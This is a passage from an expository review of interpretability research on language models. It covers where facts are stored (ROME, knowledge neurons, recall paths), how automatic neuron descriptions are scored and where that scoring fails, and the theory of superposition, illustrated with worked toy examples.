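ROME's edits also changed the free text that the model generated. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. On average, edits generalised best when made in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

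### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

The agreement between tracing and editing disappears when researchers look at facts one at a time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range normally edited, yet edits within that range still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

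ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of the variation, at most an extra 3.2%, with other editing methods and on other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was originally stored. Hase and colleagues still accept that causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact, but they consider this a different question from where an edit would best change the answer.

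Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubted that the neurons and edits involve facts at all. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. The method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Editing these neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

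ROME had different problems. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store patterns of "token expression", not knowledge.

ROME's edit fails on "Ottawa is the capital of" because it takes effect when the model processes "Canada", which hasn't yet appeared. Meng and colleagues had already noted that a fact and its reverse need separate edits. The failure is good evidence that ROME doesn't change a belief in the ordinary sense, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that feed-forward layers store facts, because a model could store each direction of a fact separately.

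### An attempt to explain recall neuron by neuron

Even if middle layers do recall facts, neither tracing nor editing explains how their neurons do it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this for one narrow task, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. They tested Pythia 2.8B on about 1,500 athletes and narrowed the recall process to five feed-forward layers. Early attention brings the first name to the surname's position, and the five layers convert the combined vector into a representation of the sport.

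The model has to compute "Michael AND Jordan" somewhere, because the layers can't just add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but an invented Michael Duncan need not. If each name contributes a fixed amount to a neuron's input, and both real players' names push the neuron over its threshold, then at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" must do so too.

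The team's simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each compute such an AND directly from the names and output everything the model knows about the athlete. Three tests contradicted it:

- The layers should then work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of ablating each neuron were almost uncorrelated.
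- The neurons that affect the output should compute the AND themselves, but typically only about 23% of the effect arose in the neuron's own nonlinearity. Earlier layers had already done the rest.

The second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each full name into a unique code, which later layers look up. If so, the person's sport should be unreadable from the early layers. But a simple classifier could partly detect the sport there, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version, in which the early layers only partly scramble the names, fits the evidence but is very hard to test.

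One neuron activated more on baseball players than on other athletes. Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also activated on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues gave up trying to explain the lookup after six to seven months of full-time work. They argue that no rule links most athletes' names to their sports, so the model must memorise each pair, and nothing in training favours intermediate steps that a person could understand. They recommended studying how the model represents and uses facts after recall and treating the lookup as a black box. The result doesn't rule out an understandable mechanism, and 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers.

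### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tested the storage claim in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 160 factual prompts. Balogh added up the outputs of all the layer's neurons except 27 that seemed to have a different role, then read the sum through the unembedding matrix. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, most of which had very predictable endings, such as "300,000 km per second". For the prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

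Balogh then used integrated gradients to find the 20 highest-scoring neurons in this layer for each of 20 prompts. Many of the same neurons appeared for nearly every prompt, which would be odd if they stored separate facts. Zeroing the 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh concluded that these neurons regulate the prediction and that the facts reach the last layer through attention.

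The rise is surprising because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, zeroing a high-scoring neuron on its own should lower the probability. One possible explanation is that zeroing 20 neurons together can have a different effect from zeroing each one separately. Another is that the ranking used the size of the scores and ignored their sign, and so would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. Balogh's procedure also differs from that of Dai and colleagues, who kept about four neurons per fact after checking them against paraphrases.

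These last-layer results can't show what middle layers do. No attention layer follows the last feed-forward layer, so its output at the subject's position can't reach the end of the prompt. The last feed-forward layer can affect the answer only at the final token, and attention may already have brought the fact there from the subject. Balogh accepts that middle layers promote correct answers, but argues that ROME changes "routing decisions" instead of stored facts. The last-layer tests don't support this claim, because ROME edits middle layers. The tests are more relevant to knowledge neurons, which Dai and colleagues found mostly in the top layers and measured at the position of the answer. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons work the same way.

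### Recall in newer models

Recent work suggests that recalling a fact involves several layers and more than one mechanism. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several independent mechanisms each add to the right answer's score. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only a few layers and filled the others with activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other layers to process Merkel's name.

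In Llama 3.1 8B, the name needed about five layers of processing on average, and in Qwen3 8B about seven. A third of the Llama paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of facts, the researchers also found a second, longer path that ended deeper in the network. The need for several layers could explain Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit at any of them could change the answer, wherever the model stores the fact. But Hochman and colleagues tested whole layers, including attention, and they don't know whether models use the second path in normal operation.

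Single neurons may still matter for identifying who or what a fact is about. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or other entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. They tested 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and for 99% of them the best candidate neuron was in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama was usually the top candidate even when they misspelled his name.

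To test whether recall depends on these neurons, they multiplied each one's activation by a negative number. At a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test. The test is harsher than ablation because the neuron subtracts three times its usual output, which may cancel information that other neurons have supplied.

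The reverse test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of an entity, and activated one entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. But they chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63% figure.

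A neuron like this appears to help the model identify Obama, after which other parts of the network can supply the facts. Dai and colleagues proposed a different role, in which a few neurons express one fact. In *Fact Finding*, by contrast, ablating a neuron had unrelated effects on different facts about Michael Jordan. The two studies used different models and methods, and Yona and colleagues found weaker causal effects in the six other models they tested. Such neurons may therefore be common only in some models and for very famous names.

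## How is a neuron's meaning tested?

Many claims about what a neuron means are based on looking for patterns in the passages that activate it most, as Geva and colleagues did for their key-value memories.

### Reading the strongest activations

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this procedure can mislead. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described historical events, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who read only one of these lists would probably have been confident about what the neuron meant.

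Many other neurons behaved similarly. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's strongest triggers or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The team also tested random directions in the same space, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for those directions. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

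Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near neighbours and resemble each other. The four sources also occupy separate regions, so the sentences at the far end differ from source to source. Some neurons did track the same thing in all four sources. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency either rose steadily or fell steadily in every source as the activation increased, which is far more pairs than chance would produce.

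These "neurons" were coordinates of the last layer's output. Hidden activations have a privileged basis, so they may do better than random directions. But relying on one source of text is a problem for them too. For example, Geva and colleagues' annotators read only Wikipedia.

### Automatic descriptions

Reading passages by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

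1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, with each token's activation rescaled to between 0 and 10, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 reads the description and a set of passages without their activations, and predicts an activation for every token. The prediction is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one.
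3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations across all tokens in ten passages. Five of these are among the neuron's strongest triggers and five are random.

If a_t is the true activation on token t, s_t is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²)

For example, suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". On the tokens "In", "2000", "and", "2001", the true activations are 0, 10, 0, 0 and the simulated ones are 0, 10, 0, 10. The score is 50/√(75 × 100), or about 0.58, compared with 1 for a perfect simulation.

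OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. A later count found about 1,700 neurons with scores above 0.8, or 0.6% of the total. The average score was 0.151. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the team kept the highest-scoring one. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. In one sample of five, a vague description about technical information scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

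The team also trained a small model to do the simulation, which made it affordable to score so many candidates. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. Because Llama's neurons are gated, the team generated separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. One neuron's activation was most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

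On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. But the simulator had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. Part of the improvement from 0.151 to 0.61 therefore comes from the change of simulator, and the two projects also used different models and texts.

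A single short description can't fit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of describing such a neuron among several language-model agents. One drafts a broad description, another splits it into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions together. A fourth rewrites each group's description, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. Scores rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 and levelled off after about five rounds. The method found around five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts are rough estimates because they depend on how finely the grouping step divides the conditions.

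A high description score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, reports a Gemma neuron that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its description scored 0.93.

### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. They then measured two kinds of error:

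- **Precision** is the share of fitting phrases that activate the neuron. GPT-3.5 listed 20 phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. Average precision was 0.64.
- **Recall** is the share of activating phrases that fit the description. The team searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted. Average recall was 0.50.

For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. These results are poor for neurons in the best-scoring 0.6%. However, the team counted any activation above zero, so a description that fits only the strong activations would have low recall.

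The choice of scoring passages can hide such errors. The strongest triggers for the neuron that activates only on "2000" all contain "2000", so the mistake about "2001" lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

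Comparing two descriptions directly can fail to catch one that is too broad. Avrahamy and colleagues asked a language model which of two descriptions better explained a passage that strongly activated the neuron. They instructed the model to choose a description with several themes if one of those themes fit the passage. This is reasonable for neurons with several meanings, but it doesn't penalise a description for including themes that the neuron ignores.

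Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that ignores the description can outscore GPT-4's simulations. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, the simulations scored 0.160 on average. The rule, which predicted 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 for every other token, scored 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't told which passages were the top ones, so it could not have used this rule. But a simulator can get part of the score by recognising the general subject of the top passages, without identifying the tokens that activate the neuron.

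Chen found a similar flaw in a quicker test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit a description. In stored tests of dictionary-learning features from GPT-2, the non-fitting examples tended to have more marks. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the non-fitting examples, reached 97% accuracy, compared with 84% for the language models.

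The descriptions do contain information. When Chen used a commercial model called Jev as the simulator for the same 400 neurons, the average score was 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the description, but doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong.

### Does the model use what the description names?

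A description can predict every activation of a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. That neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) addresses this by producing one description of the text that activates a neuron and another of the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

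To test whether a neuron carries the information in its description, Huang and colleagues used **interchange interventions**, which replace an activation with its value from a different prompt. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run the same prompt again, but set the neuron's activation to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to "2001".

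They applied the same idea to tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. In each task, they swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best matched the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

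A neuron with an accurate description can fail this test for several reasons:

- It may respond equally to every year. The description "years" is then correct, but swapping the activation between two years changes nothing.
- Other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit of the correct next year. Swapping one of them gives "2024" a logit of 9 and "2001" a logit of 1, so the answer stays the same. Six swaps would be needed to change it.
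- The model may use the neuron for something else, such as making all years less likely, as GPT-2's year-suppressing neurons do.

A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that a description of the neuron's inputs is wrong, but it is evidence against using that description to choose which neurons to edit. Single neurons can also have large effects under stronger interventions, as the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B did.

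### Weaker activations

Most descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest activations, which are a tiny part of its behaviour. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons that most influenced a particular output sometimes activated too weakly for their descriptions to cover.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a neuron can represent different concepts at different activation strengths. Its method, NeuronLens, uses texts labeled by topic, such as sports and business news. For each neuron and topic, it calculates the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ, and assigns the topic the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.

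For example, suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on sports news, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on business news. The range is 1.5 to 2.5 for sports and 3 to 5 for business. The neuron's top passages would all be about business. Setting the neuron to zero would affect both topics, but doing so only when its activation is between 1.5 and 2.5 would affect mainly sports.

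Haider and colleagues compared these two interventions on the neurons with the largest average activations for each topic, using the top half of neurons in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when classifying texts about the target topic and about other topics.

| Model and texts | Target topic: whole neuron | Target topic: range only | Other topics: whole neuron | Other topics: range only |
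|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news (4 topics) | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia (14 topics) | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The range method removed the target topic almost as well as setting whole neurons to zero, and it did less damage elsewhere. It also did less harm to Llama's general language ability. For the news topics, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range method and to 12.8 with zeroing.

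But the ranges often overlap, especially in Llama. On the encyclopedia texts, the ranges overlapped by less than 25% in two-thirds of the comparisons between topics in GPT-2, but in only about a quarter of those in Llama. This fits the table, where Llama lost 48 to 66 points on other topics even with the range method. The table's comparison also favours the range method because changing fewer activations usually does less damage, whatever the ranges represent. Randomly chosen ranges of the same width would be a fairer baseline.

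These neurons were also coordinates of a whole layer's output, mostly in the second-to-last layer, so the numbers may not apply to hidden activations in feed-forward layers. Still, the results are a good reason to check what a neuron does at ordinary activation strengths before naming it.

### What a sound claim about a neuron needs

Suppose researchers claim that a neuron detects years and helps the model work out which year comes next. Each part of the claim needs its own test:

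- **Precision:** the neuron should activate on a wide range of years, including ones that don't appear in its top passages.
- **Recall:** most of the passages that activate the neuron should contain years, and the passages should come from several kinds of text.
- **Weaker activations:** the passages should include moderate and weak activations. If only the strongest ones involve years, the claim should cover only those.
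- **Intervention:** changing the activation should change the predicted year in the expected way, and by more than changing random neurons does.

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few neurons, can add to this evidence by showing whether other neurons carry the same information, but it doesn't replace the intervention.

Language-model agents can now run much of this process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a system that proposes, tests and refines descriptions, and can also intervene on the model. HYVE, the system in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), first states which result would refute its hypothesis about a component, then writes and runs the experiment's code. If the hypothesis fails, it proposes a new one.

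An agent that keeps revising a description until it passes a test may produce one that fits only that test, so the final check needs new data. Choi and colleagues did this for their best-of-25 descriptions and found that scores on new passages differed from the original scores by only 0.04 on average. But most of those passages again triggered the neurons strongly, so the check doesn't show how well the descriptions fit weaker activations.

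## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things?

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows a polysemantic neuron that activates on six unrelated phrases. One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model has more features than neurons and so must use some neurons for several features. Researchers sometimes treat polysemanticity and superposition as synonyms, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

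### A toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a small network would store more features than it had dimensions. They used artificial data, so they knew what the features were. Each input x is a list of feature values. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how heavily errors on that feature count.

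The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps Wᵢ · Wⱼ between directions. Training minimises the weighted squared error, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs.

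When only feature i is active, its own output is ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ), which is correct if Wᵢ has length 1 and the bias is zero. Every other output j should be zero, but it equals ReLU((Wⱼ · Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ). The result is an error called interference if the directions Wⱼ and Wᵢ overlap positively, but ReLU removes the error if they overlap negatively. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, although it makes the outputs for active features too weak.

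When features are very sparse, almost every input with any active features has exactly one. The network can then let features overlap in ways that would cause large errors if several were active together.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case with more than one dimension has three features, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates with colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions are 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. With no bias, the network gives these results:

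| Active features | Input x | WᵀWx | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Red and green | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

One feature comes back perfectly, two come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

The alternative is to give red and green a dimension each and ignore blue, which produces an error of 1 whenever blue is active. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The average error is then p if blue is ignored, and 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the 120° arrangement. At p = 0.01, the 120° arrangement has an average error of about 0.00015, which is 66 times smaller than the 0.01 from ignoring blue. At p = 0.5, its average error is 0.56 compared with 0.5, so overlapping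 is worse. The two options have equal average error at about p = 0.46.

The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, the output for red alone would be (1, −0.5, −0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The average squared error would be 1.5p + 1.5p², which is more than p however sparse the features are.

Both coordinates of h are polysemantic here. The first is 1 for red and −0.5 for green or blue, while the second is positive for green and negative for blue.

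### When does a feature get its own dimension?

With two features and one dimension, the network has three sensible options. It can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. In the last case, the features cancel each other when both are active.

Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, and each is again 1 with probability p. The expected loss is pI if the second is dropped, p if the first is dropped, and p²(1 + I) if they share the dimension. Sharing gives the lowest loss when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). This limit is p = 1/2 if the features are equally important and p = 1/11 if one is ten times as important as the other. In the second case, when p is above 1/11, the loss is lowest if the dimension represents only the more important feature.

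Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions in a "phase diagram" by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Their features took values between 0 and 1, so their exact boundaries differ from those above, but they found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

Larger networks followed the same pattern. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the data became sparser, features began to share dimensions, starting with the less important ones. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that often occurred together stayed perpendicular when there were enough dimensions.

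With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The team measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. The team thought there was a good chance such neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

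The vector h has no privileged basis, so it is more like the residual stream than like the neurons of a feed-forward layer. The team therefore built a second version that applied a ReLU to h as well, and features then lined up with neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the data was dense, but as the data became sparser, more neurons represented several. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

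### From storing features to computing with them

A feed-forward layer also has to compute new features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing all 100 exactly would take 200 neurons. The network still approximated the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons when the inputs were sparse enough.

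Many of the model's neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. That would explain why some neurons in language models seem easy to interpret in the passages that activate them most strongly but confusing elsewhere.

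*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves results about computing "A and B" for every pair of yes-or-no features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With F features, that takes F(F − 1)/2 neurons.

One method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron activates when at least two of its features are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are on (their AND). If only features 1 and 5 are on, the few of those neurons that are also connected to 5 activate wrongly, but most stay at zero, so the average stays low. Each neuron is polysemantic because it helps compute many ANDs.

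If the number of features on at once is capped, the number of neurons needed to keep the error below ε grows only as log⁸F/ε², where F is the total number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √F/ε². Both rates describe growth at very large F. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that log⁸F is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features.

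### How many functions can n neurons compute?

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many functions a network can compute. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of K different pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. K pairs have K! orderings, so the weights must hold at least log₂(K!) bits, which is roughly K log K. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, K can be at most of order n²/log n. For 1,000 neurons per layer, that is about 100,000 functions, ignoring constants.

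They also constructed networks that come close to the limit, computing K ANDs without error using on the order of √K log K neurons. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, because the number of sparse features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

If about √F neurons are enough for the F²/2 ANDs in the all-pairs task, then n neurons compute about n⁴/2. This exceeds the limit but doesn't contradict it, because the limit applies to networks that can be set up to compute any list. The all-pairs task has only one list, so the weights don't have to specify it. Shi and colleagues add that a fair comparison must also count the resources used to encode the inputs and read out the answers.

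Small errors can build up as later layers use earlier layers' answers. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct these errors, which lets a deep network of width n simulate a Boolean circuit of width about n^1.5. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit get closer to n² because their networks apply a threshold after every stage, which restores exact zeros and ones.

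The required width also depends on what counts as success. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how wide a vector must be for all pairwise ANDs to be readable from it, with a separate output unit for each AND. When only k of the F features are on, and k is small enough, a width of about 8k log F makes every answer correct with high probability. Making the average number of errors approach zero requires twice that width, because a few inputs each produce many errors. Choosing the best threshold for the output units reduces the two widths to 2k log F and 4k log F.

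### Does training find such solutions?

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Hänni and colleagues showed that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on the pairwise task with its first layer frozen at random values learned much the same pattern of readout weights as a network with every layer trained. Finding "A and B" in a layer's activations with a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that combination, since a classifier might also find it in a random layer.

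Better evidence for computation in superposition comes from a network with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An earlier version of this experiment had seemed to show it, but the network's advantage came from a side effect of the residual connection. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that connection in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). With the usual squared error, the network computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the functions.

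In the second solution, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the input, the researchers took the activation values caused by one input and placed them on another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output became the one for the second input.

So training can produce computation in superposition, depending on the loss. Language models mostly train on yet another loss, the log-probability of the next token, so neither result establishes what their feed-forward layers do.

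### Sparse probing in real language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature, such as whether a text is in French, from at most k of a layer's hidden activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + c

The classifier predicts that the feature is present if the score is high enough. If it is accurate at k = 1, a single neuron carries the information. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 but good with a handful of neurons, the information is spread over a small group.

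They scored each classifier on new data by its F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. Suppose a one-neuron classifier flags all 100 French passages and 300 others. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. High recall with low precision means that the neuron is polysemantic or detects something broader than French. High precision with low recall suggests that it detects something narrower, such as French nouns.

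The team tested over 100 features, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, and found a contrast between layers:

- In **early layers**, many neurons activate on large collections of unrelated phrases, and small groups of them represent a feature together. For example, if three neurons all respond to "hot dog" but no other phrase activates all three, their sum picks out "hot dog" even though each neuron alone is ambiguous. Statistics of the weights also suggest that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest.
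- In **middle layers**, some neurons seem to be dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is French or Python code.

Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into more specific features, and others hardly changed.

The contrast fits the toy model if specific phrases are rare and numerous, while properties like "this is French" are fewer, more common and useful for many predictions. But it isn't conclusive, because superposition requires more features than neurons, and the team tested about 100 features in layers with thousands of neurons. They also thought current methods couldn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. A classifier only learns to separate its training examples, so one trained on politicians' names and random words may have found a neuron for people in general.

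### Other explanations

A neuron may respond to unrelated features because the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can be recovered without interference because the directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and their values can still be recovered, without referring to neurons.

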